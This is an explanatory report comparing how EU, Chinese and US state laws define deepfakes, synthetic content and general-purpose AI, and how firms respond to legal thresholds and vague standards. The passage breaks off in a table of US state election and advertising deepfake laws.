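# How legal definitions of deepfakes, synthetic content and general-purpose AI change what developers do

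## What legal definitions do and which laws are compared

A legal definition sets what a word means for the purposes of one law. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on these definitions because words like "deepfake" have no settled meaning in everyday speech. The European Union, China and many US states now have rules on deepfakes, synthetic content and general-purpose AI. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video that AI has made or altered and that could pass as authentic. Synthetic content is anything that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not it could deceive anyone. General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Each law defines these terms in its own words, and those definitions determine which companies have to act.

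A developer that falls just outside a legal definition has none of the duties attached to it. Developers may therefore have a reason to redesign a product, hold it back from one market or train a smaller model. A law can leave room for these changes without developers making them. Showing that a definition caused a change is harder than showing that the change happened, because companies also alter their products to save money, protect their reputation and comply with other laws.

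### From definition to duty

Most of these rules share a structure. The law defines a thing, such as an AI system that generates images, and an actor, such as the company that sells the system, and then lists exceptions. The duty applies only when both are in scope, meaning that they fit the definitions and no exception covers them.

One example is the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive body reads Article 50, which covers transparency. A provider must mark content only if its AI system can generate or manipulate synthetic audio, images, video or text and no exception applies, such as the one for help with standard editing. A provider that has this duty and does not mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million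 or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but they are the fullest account of when the Commission thinks the duty to mark content applies.

The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds an image generator and makes its own advertisements with it is both. A company that modifies another firm's generative system with new training data and offers the result under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system. An advertiser that commissions a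 campaign and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, and neither is an online platform that only hosts what other people have made.

Marking and labelling are also easy to confuse. Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in the output, such as a watermark (a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can find) or metadata (information stored with the file). Article 50 requires providers to mark output and to make a means of detecting the mark available. Labelling means adding a notice that people can see or hear, stating that AI made or altered the content. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. A deployer cannot treat the provider's mark as a label, because an ordinary viewer would need a tool to read it.

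### One photo editor, several answers

If a company sells a photo editor with several AI functions, the Commission's guidelines and examples lead to different results depending on which function is used and who uses it.

| What happens in the editor | Must the provider mark? | Must the user label? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes red-eye, crops slightly or sharpens a photo | No | No |
| A hobbyist generates a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |
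| A parent makes a realistic fake family scene for a Christmas card | Yes | No |
| An agency makes a realistic fake of a celebrity promoting a client's product | Yes | Yes |
| The editor's own company makes such a fake for its own advertising | Yes | Yes, and the company owes both duties |

The sphinx must be marked because it is synthetic content, but it is not a deepfake because nobody is likely to mistake it for a real event. The Christmas card may well contain a deepfake. The parent doesn't have to label it because the use is private, but the company behind the editor must still mark it. The agency has to label its content but not mark it, because it did not build the editor.

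The marking duty applies to individual outputs, not to the whole product. The guidelines expressly allow a system that makes both minor and substantial edits to leave the minor ones unmarked. The developer of an image editor therefore has to sort its functions into those that require marking and those that don't, and some can fall into either group. Removing a person from an existing picture calls for a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the image, but the Commission lists removing a passer-by from the background among edits that may be too insignificant to produce a deepfake. The same "erase" button could remove a stranger from a holiday photo or a minister from a photo of a meeting. The software may have no good way to tell these edits apart, so the developer must either build a test for whether an edit changes the image's meaning and substance or mark everything the button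 produces.

Whether a product's output must be marked can also change while the product stays the same. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treated AI translation and the colouring of black-and-white images as substantive changes that required marking. The Commission exempted both in the final text of July. A developer who added a watermark to a colouring tool in response to the draft would have done work that the final guidelines did not require.

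Some special rules relax a duty without removing it. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission has in mind cases such as a film with a digitally de-aged actor. If a work is both creative and informative, its informative side takes priority and the ordinary labelling rule applies.

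### Catching too much, catching too little

A legal definition stands in for a harm that the legislature wants to prevent, but the two rarely match exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not cause the harm, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. The photo editor illustrates both. If the harm is deception, marking the flying sphinx does very little to prevent it. Yet a private person can post a deepfake on social media without a label. The Commission gives this as an example of use outside the deployer's duty, even though viewers are deceived as much as they would be if a professional had made the deepfake.

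The Commission wants marking to prevent deception and also to let people tell AI content from other content and check where it came from. By that measure the sphinx belongs in scope. The amateur's deepfake should still carry the provider's mark, and other laws on fraud, privacy or sexual abuse continue to apply. The mark only helps if somebody reads it, though. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require this of platforms that only pass content along.

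Exceptions narrow a definition that covers too much, but they can also leave out things it should cover. The Commission exempts source code, single words and image captions from the marking duty. It also exempts some industrial and business-to-business systems if their output is strictly technical, will be seen only by a limited, pre-defined group of professionals, and is not meant to leave the company. It set these conditions because an exception for all "business use" would have exempted a great deal of advertising.

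Lawmakers also have to choose between a bright-line threshold and a case-by-case standard. A bright line depends on a fact that anyone with the records can check, such as a driver's speed or a person's age. The main example in AI law is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. A model with such capabilities is classed as a systemic-risk model, which brings stricter duties. US lawmakers have preferred a higher figure. The Next Web (2026) described a state bill that covered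 only companies using at least 10^26 operations.

A case-by-case standard requires judgement rather than a numerical threshold. The Act's test for a deepfake is whether content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful, and the Commission tells deployers to weigh the resemblance, message, setting and likely audience together.

A developer can predict the result of a bright line before spending any money, and a regulator can apply it easily, but the number is only a proxy for danger. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 operations may behave almost exactly like one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, yet the presumption applies to only the second. A standard follows the harm more closely and is harder to sidestep with small adjustments. But nobody knows for certain how it applies until an authority or a court decides, so a cautious company may label far more than it needs to.

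In practice the laws mix bright-line rules with vague standards. The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model presents systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it on other criteria. The Commission may also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The deepfake test is a vague standard, but its long list of worked examples makes parts of it almost as definite as a bright-line rule.

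### The laws and their dates

The table gives the laws under comparison, with the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties on model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Marking, labelling and disclosure of AI interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| China, deep synthesis provisions | Services that generate or alter content by algorithm | 10 January 2023 |
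| China, interim measures on generative AI | Generative AI services offered to the public | 15 August 2023 |
| China, labelling measures | Visible notices and hidden marks | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Marking, labelling and detection tools | 2 August 2026 |
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Safety transparency for the largest models | 1 January 2026 |
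| New York RAISE Act | Safety duties for the largest models | 1 January 2027 |
| State election and sexual deepfake statutes | Particular harmful uses | Various, from 2019 |

The EU entries have changed most recently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. It is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to its recitals, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The regulation gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August a four-month grace period for marking. The grace period covered only marking, so a chatbot that also produced images still had to tell people from 2 August that they were dealing with AI. Content from before that date does not need to be marked retroactively.

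The grace period ended on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that a new prohibition began the same day on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A mark or label does not make such a system lawful. The ban has its own definitions and exceptions. For example, it covers a general image generator only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

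China's rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, acting with other ministries. "Deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term in use before chatbots became a mass product, means technology that uses algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The 2023 measures on generative AI added duties for services open to the public in mainland China. The 2025 labelling measures require both an explicit label that users can perceive and an implicit label hidden in the file's metadata. In the terms used for the EU, these are labelling and marking, respectively. Most recently, amendments to the broader Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a provision on AI that sets general policy on support and oversight and does not replace the three sets of rules.

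State laws in the United States fall into separate groups. California's AI Transparency Act is the closest to Article 50, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start from 1 January 2026 to the day the EU duties began. California's frontier law and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, meaning models above a high compute threshold, and do not depend on whether an image looks real. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, but its duties have not yet begun.

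Deepfake statutes are older and more numerous. In 2019 Texas passed a law against deceptive election videos, and Virginia extended its law on non-consensual intimate images to cover fakes. Around half the states now have a statute on election deepfakes, and most have one on sexual deepfakes. The election laws have proved vulnerable to court challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California statutes from the previous year, one because it conflicted with federal law on platform liability and the other on free speech grounds. Congress addressed sexual deepfakes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It is the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills from the law firm Steptoe.

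No federal statute overrides state AI laws generally. The main attempts have been a December 2025 executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The June draft of a House bill would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, but one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, nevertheless expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change in control.

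## Why a firm acts differently near a legal line

Each of these laws imposes costs on the companies it covers, and a company near the edge of a definition can often choose whether to be covered. Economists have studied that choice for decades, mostly in labour, tax and accident law. In their models, firms behave differently near a sharp line than near a vague one.

### A sharp line

In an invented example, a law applies to every firm above a certain size, and complying costs each one €5 million regardless of size. One firm would earn an extra €3 million by growing slightly past the line, so it stays below, because crossing would leave it €2 million worse off. A second firm would earn an extra €20 million by growing well past the line, so it crosses, pays the €5 million and keeps €15 million.

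A firm's decision depends on how much profit it loses by stopping at the line instead of growing to its preferred size. A firm that wants to be only just above the line loses very little, because the last bit of growth before the preferred size adds almost nothing to profit. The loss rises faster and faster as the preferred size moves further above the line. If it rises with the square of the distance, and a firm that wants to be 10% above the line loses €3 million by stopping there, then a firm that wants to be 13% above loses about €5 million. One that wants to be 26% above loses about €20 million. If crossing the line costs about €5 million, firms whose preferred size is up to 13% above it stop at the line, and all others choose their preferred size. A count of firms by size would therefore show a cluster just below the line and a gap just above it.

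Larger firms can ignore the line only because the cost in this example is fixed. If each additional employee or sale adds to the cost of compliance, firms far above the line shrink a little too. A researcher can use this difference to work out, from firm sizes alone, what kind of cost the law imposes.

The model also assumes that a firm above the line obeys the law. In practice, a firm can cross the line and not comply, or report a size smaller than the true one.

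### French firms and the fiftieth employee

The best-known measurement comes from France, where a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted firms at each size in French tax records. Their main estimates cover manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in the year 2000.

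To measure how the law distorted firm sizes, Garicano and colleagues needed to estimate what the sizes would have been without it. In most countries firm sizes follow a power law, meaning that firms become rarer with size at a steady proportional rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this appears as a straight line. The French line broke at 50 employees. There were too many firms just below 50 and too few between 50 and about 58, after which the line resumed at a lower level. From the excess below 50, the width of the gap and the drop in the line, they estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

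Other evidence supported this. US firms showed no bulge at 50. About 12% of French firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of firms that had 47. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, as the model predicts if capable firms limit their growth to stay below it.

The cost estimate depends heavily on the model. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) explains the same jump with a one-off cost of about one year's average salary and a payroll tax of only 0.04%. In that model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

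A more serious problem is that firms themselves reported the headcounts in the tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed jumped from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size did.

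Firms could safely under-report their headcount because the figure on the tax form did not affect their tax bill and a false one carried no real penalty. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, add that the legal headcount depended on details of employment contracts that neither individual workers nor unions with no presence in the firm could see. The declared number was often the only public one, so a union looking for firms that owed their staff a works council had to rely on it.

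Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it minor. They argued that workers are harder to hide than revenue, and found that investment and working hours also shifted near 50 workers. They also saw a break in payroll data, though it was weaker.

The most recent official study is closer to the critics' view. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, a paper from the government advisory body France Stratégie, counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns. Social security records for the same year showed no marked cluster just below 50. They trust the social security records more, because nobody checks the headcount on the tax form and a third of returns leave it out. They still found a modest surplus of firms with 30 to 50 employees, and those firms grew slightly more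 slowly than expected.

The French threshold therefore seems to have had a small effect on how many people firms employed and a much larger one on how many they declared. Developers likewise count their own training compute, so a cluster of declared figures just under a compute threshold would not by itself show that anyone had trained a smaller model.

### A vague line

When a law uses a standard such as "would falsely appear to be authentic", a firm may not know whether the law applies to it. It can still weigh the cost of complying against the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

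A company may be almost sure that its video is not a deepfake but still see a 1% chance that an authority will investigate, disagree and impose a €15 million fine, the fixed ceiling for breaches of the AI Act's transparency rules. The expected fine is then €150,000. If a label costs €20,000, adding one is cheaper, so the company labels the video. With these figures, a label costs less than the expected fine whenever the chance of the fine is above roughly 1 in 750.

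The comparison can easily favour leaving the label off, because authorities need not impose the maximum fine. If the likely fine is €1 million, the same 1% chance gives an expected fine of only €10,000, which is less than the label costs. A label may also cost far more than the work of adding it if it puts customers off.

Vagueness can therefore produce too much compliance or too little. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper that preceded their better-known 1986 article, worked out when each happens. In one example, a railway's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of fire risk the railway chooses, B(x) its profit from running more trains or spending less on spark prevention, and L(x) the expected damage to the farmers. The best level for society is x\*, where a little more risk would add exactly as much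 to the railway's profit as to the farmers' losses.

A court sets the legal limit only after the railway has acted. F(x) is the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, which would make the railway liable. If a liable railway pays for all the damage, its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At x\*, the extra profit from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where the dash means the rate of change. If the result is positive, the railway takes more risk than is best for society. If it is negative, the railway is too careful. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the reason to take care. The part after it reflects the fact that each extra bit of care makes liability less likely, and so reduces the chance of paying the whole bill.

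That second effect can be strong. In an invented example, the railway expects to cause €10 million of damage and puts its chance of being held liable at 30%. New equipment would cut the damage by €100,000 and the chance of liability to 28%. The railway's expected bill would fall from €3 million to €2.772 million, so it would pay up to €228,000 for equipment that prevents €100,000 of damage.

Courts sometimes charge only for the damage beyond what the legal limit would have allowed. The same €50,000 device would then save the railway less than €30,000, so the railway would turn it down even though it was well worth buying. Under this rule, uncertainty can only lead to too little care, because a firm that slightly exceeds the limit owes almost nothing.

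How cautious a firm is near a legal line depends heavily on the penalty for a slight breach. A flat fine that is large compared with the extra harm tends to make firms too cautious, while a penalty that starts near zero and grows with the harm lets them take more risk. Calfee and Craswell showed that when the standard is unclear, the right penalty is sometimes lower than the harm. Raising penalties to make up for offenders who are never caught, once a common recommendation in law and economics, can then be a mistake.

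Later work has moved away from their model, which assumes that firms care only about average outcomes and all face the same costs. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that clearer law tends to increase compliance, and that the market for legal advice reduces compliance over time. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why large companies lobby for clarity and will even accept stricter rules to get it. A company that has already chosen its best level of effort gains little by adjusting when the law becomes less certain, but the greater risk of a regulator's disapproval reduces its profit directly.

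### Rules, standards and creative compliance

Legislators can choose how much uncertainty to create. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of who works out what the law means, and when. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts. A standard takes less work to write, but everyone who wants to obey it has to interpret it, and so does the court that later applies it. A rule is therefore the better choice when many people often face the same question. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

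Kaplow separated the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be crude, like the AI Act's compute threshold, or elaborate. When the Commission publishes worked examples for the deepfake test, it interprets the test once, so thousands of deployers do not each have to pay a lawyer to interpret it.

A clear rule has the drawback that a firm can see exactly how to stay outside it. In the early 1990s, the socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used the term "creative compliance" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A French company that needed 50 employees could split into two companies of 25, neither of which would owe the duties that start at 50. Garicano and colleagues note that splitting requires separate accounts and proof that each company runs itself, and means a loss of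 control. They also found the break at 50 among stand-alone firms, so splitting cannot explain all of it. Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for new subsidiaries, machines replacing workers, and extra trainees and apprentices, but found no sign of any of them in the data.

A company that splits in two to stay under a legal threshold is practicing avoidance, which is lawful, but one that declares 49 employees when it has 53 is making a false statement. The line between avoidance and evasion is often harder to find than in these examples. *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, a case study of tax lawyers, cites McBarnet and Whelan among those who see no firm line between them. People also disagree about whether creative compliance is acceptable. *Reconceptualising corporate compliance*, a thesis on company conduct, argues that companies ought to follow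 the spirit of the law and criticizes the view that keeping to its letter is a legitimate business strategy.

A legislature can respond by writing the purpose into the law as a broad standard, such as a ban on arrangements whose main aim is to escape a duty, but this creates more uncertainty.

### How to tell whether the law was the cause

A developer that stops just short of a compute threshold may be avoiding the law, but it may also have run out of money or chips, or found a training method that needed less compute. The stopping point alone is not enough to identify the reason.

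The most convincing evidence comes from changing only the law. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studied a Finnish rule under which firms paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their equipment and buildings, was above €50,500. Finland abolished the rule in 2009. Using only data from before the abolition, the paper estimated how many firms of each size there would have been without the threshold. The actual number above the line was about 18% lower than the estimate. After the abolition, the actual distribution closely matched the estimate.

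The shortage of firms in the Finnish result extended to those with more than eight times the threshold amount, contrary to the simple model, in which firms far above a line ignore it. A firm that holds back its growth one year starts the next year smaller, so many firms never reach the size they otherwise would have.

Jysmä and colleagues also show how a before-and-after comparison can fail. The usual method compares the change among firms above the line with the change among firms below it, assuming that those below are unaffected. In Finland this showed almost no effect, but some firms had stayed below the line because of the tax and grew past it when the tax ended. After correcting for this, they found that the tax had reduced employment, capital and value added among the firms it affected by about 10%. Comparing AI models in scope with models just outside it risks the same error, because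 some developers may have chosen to be outside.

A change that follows a reform may also have other causes. A French law of 2019 softened the 50-employee threshold from January 2020, so that a firm takes on the duties only after five consecutive years above it. In the tax returns, the ratio of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees to firms declaring 48 or 49 rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.52 in 2022, but it had been rising since 2017, before the reform. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that firms may also have declared more accurately because the social security agency has sent them its own count of their staff since 2018. The modest surplus of firms with 30 to 50 employees did not change after the reform.

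Too few companies train the largest AI models to draw the kind of graph that Garicano and colleagues drew from French tax records, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions. It is strongest when a company sells the same product with a feature in one country and without it in another, and the only relevant difference is the law. It is also strong when a company changes a product as a legal duty begins and reverses the change once the definition no longer covers the product. Internal documents from the time can show what the company weighed. Public explanations are weaker evidence, because a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame the law, and one that wants to look responsible has a reason not to mention it.

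## How the three systems define a deepfake

The EU and many US states have written their own definitions of a deepfake into law. China's rules use the term "deep synthesis" instead. They regulate deep synthesis services according to what the software can do, with a stricter labelling duty where the output may confuse the public. The EU definition matters most to whoever publishes a video, China's to whoever runs the tool that made it, and most of the state definitions to people who spread fakes of candidates shortly before an election.

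### The four criteria in the EU definition

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission divides the quoted wording into four criteria, all of which the content must meet: resemblance, the existence of the subject, the kind of subject, and a false appearance of authenticity or truth.

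Resemblance requires a high level of similarity, but not an exact copy. The deployer has to compare the content with its subject and judge how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech.

The Commission reads "existing" far more broadly than the word seems to suggest. It covers any subject that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, so a realistic image of an invented woman meets the criterion. Subjects that defy physics or biology and have no potential to mislead do not, and the Commission gives dragons, people flying unaided and elephants driving cars as examples.

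The Commission relies on the purpose of the rule, since an invented witness to an invented explosion can deceive viewers as well as a real person can. The argument for a narrower reading is that courts normally try to give every word of a law some effect, and if anything plausible counts as "existing", the word adds little to the requirement that content look authentic. The Court of Justice could still adopt the narrower reading. Until it does, an advertiser who leaves a realistic invented person unlabelled takes the risk that the Commission's view will prevail.

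The definition covers more than people. Objects include buildings, artworks and consumer goods, "entities" are living things other than humans, and events are realistic scenes of any kind. An AI-generated picture of a product can be a deepfake, and so need a label, if it makes the product look better than it is and could mislead buyers. An advertisement showing a real car against an AI-generated background is not a deepfake and needs no label, as long as it does not mislead people about the car.

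False appearance is the criterion that takes the most judgement to apply. "Authentic" refers to where content came from and how it was made, and "truthful" to whether the facts in it are right. Content meets the criterion if it falsely appears to be either. The Commission's examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the past year's results. Even if every figure in the speech is correct, the video falsely appears authentic because the chief executive never gave the speech.

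The test is objective, so deployers must label a deepfake whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. Photorealistic content is more likely to be a deepfake, but the setting also matters. Cinema audiences do not expect scenery to be real, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a fully AI-generated actor or a replica of a dead actor is. Documentary viewers expect accuracy, so an untruthful scene in a documentary can also be a deepfake.

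The definition refers to how content appears to "a person". In the Commission's reading, the deployer must consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the content, rather than an average person. This includes children, older people and others who know little about AI, and content that would fool them may count as a deepfake. But the deployer does not have to plan for strangers reposting the content elsewhere, so a clip that appears only in a company newsletter or on a subscribers' page does not have to meet the standard for the general public.

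A company may therefore be able to change a clip's legal status by choosing where to show it, without editing the clip. This approach stops working with the avatar of the chief executive, because the staff who see it are the people most likely to believe it.

The Act's definition also requires the use of AI, so a convincing fake made by hand is not a deepfake under the Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses almost the same words in Article 35 but covers fakes made with any tool. It lists prominently marking such content as one of the measures the largest platforms may take to reduce risk.

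### The lighter rule for art and satire

The lighter disclosure rule covers deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The Commission defines these categories fairly broadly. Creative works involve creative choices and are not mainly functional or technical, and satirical works use humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures.

The word "evidently" narrows these categories further. Viewers must be able to tell what kind of work they are seeing from its style, where it appears and their own expectations. If they could be in doubt, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The lighter rule covers an image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. It does not cover realistic Holocaust scenes on social media, or an image falsely implying that celebrities did something, with no satirical or fictional purpose.

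The Commission also lists AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as an example of an artistic deepfake. This suggests that a recognisable style can be enough for resemblance, in which case the definition would cover a great deal of music that copies nobody's voice.

The Commission accepts that some advertisements are evidently creative or fictional and can use the lighter rule, but content that is exclusively commercial, and recognisable as such, cannot. It excludes a video in the style of a teleshopping channel with simulated customers, and one in which a realistic synthetic influencer only shows how a sponsored product works. Advertisers who dislike prominent labels therefore have some reason to add a plot or make the fiction more obvious. A cheese advertisement in which mice debate cheese needs no label at all, because nobody would think the mice were real.

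Even under the lighter rule, a film-maker who uses a living actor's face has to comply with data protection law and respect the actor's rights over their own image.

### Where photo processing becomes manipulation

Two years before the guidelines, Meding and Sorge (2024) argued in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* that the Act gave no workable line between processing a photo and manipulating it. They reasoned that no digital photo records reality directly. A sensor usually measures only one colour at each pixel, and software works out the others. The camera then removes noise, corrects lens distortion and adjusts colours for the lighting. The photographer also influences the result by choosing a position and a focal length. Since every photo has been altered, the word "manipulated" cannot by itself separate deepfakes from other photos.

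Meding and Sorge discuss an example from Samsung phones. In March 2023 a Reddit user presented evidence that some models recognise the moon in a photo and add lunar texture that the camera could not have captured. Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning to improve moon shots. Meding and Sorge did not consider the result a deepfake in itself, because the moon looks the way the photo shows it.

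They did see two ways it could become one. A viewer may assume everything else in the picture is as sharp as the moon, and so believe that a blurred surface is smooth. The phone may also mistake something else for the moon. The Reddit user had triggered the feature by photographing a computer screen.

Meding and Sorge found Google's Best Take a harder case. The phone takes a series of group photos and swaps in faces from different shots, so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. The finished picture shows a moment that never happened. Most viewers would still call it authentic, since all the smiles occurred within about ten seconds of each other. But moods can change in that time, and someone may have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke that mocked them. Meding and Sorge concluded that such a photo may well be a deepfake.

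Their third example concerns the provider's duty to mark, which does not apply when a system leaves "the input data" or "the semantics thereof" substantially unaltered. Meding and Sorge took a photo and made two edited copies. In one they added a stylised pistol, and in the other they slightly changed the brightness around a hand. They then measured how far each copy differed from the original, using

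√( average of (new value − old value)² )

over the red, green and blue values of all the pixels. The answer was 1.83 for both copies. A provider could therefore argue that adding the pistol barely altered the data, and that no mark was necessary, although the meaning of the picture had changed completely. They wanted lawmakers to delete the words about input data and keep only the test of meaning.

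The guidelines settle several of these doubts, at least until a court rules. Meding and Sorge did not know whose perception counted, and the guidelines now specify the foreseeable audience, including people in it who are more easily misled. They asked whether a fake face had to belong to a real person, and the Commission thinks it does not. They were unsure whether the provider and the deployer both had to act, and the Commission has confirmed that both must.

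Routine corrections such as noise reduction, colour correction and cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to matter, depending on how they affect the viewer. Journalists have less leeway, because substantial changes to the background of a news photo can affect whether readers find it authentic.

Best Take remains hard to classify. Swapping a face could be one of the "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" that the Commission regards as minor, but the Commission also counts people's actual behaviour and the accurate course of an event as part of authenticity. The labelling duty excludes private use, so a wedding photographer or a press agency has to resolve the question but a parent does not, and the phone's maker cannot know which of them is taking the picture.

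The pistol would need a mark under the Commission's test of meaning and substance. The Act, as Jarovsky quoted it in December 2026, still contains the wording that troubled Meding and Sorge, so a provider can still raise the argument in court.

### China: what the service does

Chinese regulators also worried about deception. The South China Morning Post's *China's internet censors target deepfake tech to curb online disinformation* reported the internet regulator's concern that criminals would use the technology for online scams. The rules also have political aims. China Law Translate's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* opens with promoting "Core Socialist Values" and protecting national security.

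Whether a service falls under these provisions does not depend on how convincing its output is. Article 23, which the online reference Longterm Wiki reproduces in English, lists six kinds of function:

- generating or editing text;
- synthesising or converting speech;
- generating music and editing background sound;
- generating or altering faces, gestures and other biometric features in images and video;
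- generating, enhancing or restoring other parts of images and video;
- creating digital characters and virtual scenes.

The list includes image enhancement, so Samsung's moon feature would probably count as deep synthesis whether or not the moon looked authentic. The provisions also cover text, which cannot be a deepfake under EU law, however misleading it is.

Deception matters at the next step, under Article 17, which sets how strict the labelling must be. Providers must put a conspicuous label on content from listed services if it may confuse or mislead the public. These services include chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, voice cloning, face generation and face swapping, and realistic immersive scenes. Conventus Law, a legal news site, says the list's final, general category covers other scenarios that may cause confusion or misunderstanding among the public.

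For any other deep synthesis service, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users that they can use it, according to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights. Article 18 forbids anyone from deleting, altering or hiding the labels.

The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 kept this test. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that providers must visibly label content that could mislead or confuse the public, for example with a text notice in a chatbot. The provisions have no counterpart to the EU's lighter rule for art and satire, and they apply whether or not the subject exists or could plausibly exist. They also protect real people by requiring providers that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to inform the person whose features they are editing and get that person's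 consent.

Under the Chinese rules, a developer can predict much of this from a product's features. Face-swapping is on the list of named functions, so a company that makes a face-swapping app can build the label in once, whatever pictures its users make. In the EU, each professional user has to judge whether each video is a deepfake. The Chinese approach is closer to a bright-line rule for the functions it names, but it requires labels on more content that would have fooled nobody. The general category at the end of the list also leaves other developers as uncertain as they would be under a standard.

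### US states: particular people at particular times

US state definitions are narrower, because most legislatures wrote them to deal with one harm. The election deepfake laws in Minnesota, Texas and California differ considerably in their details. New York's 2025 advertising law has a different aim and defines its subject in almost the opposite way. The table gives the Minnesota law as amended in 2024 and California's 2019 law, which legislators extended in 2022 until the end of 2026.

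| | Minnesota, elections | Texas, elections | California, elections | New York, advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Passes as a real recording of something a person did not say or do | Appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Looks authentic to a reasonable person and gives a fundamentally different impression from the original | Gives the impression of a human performer |
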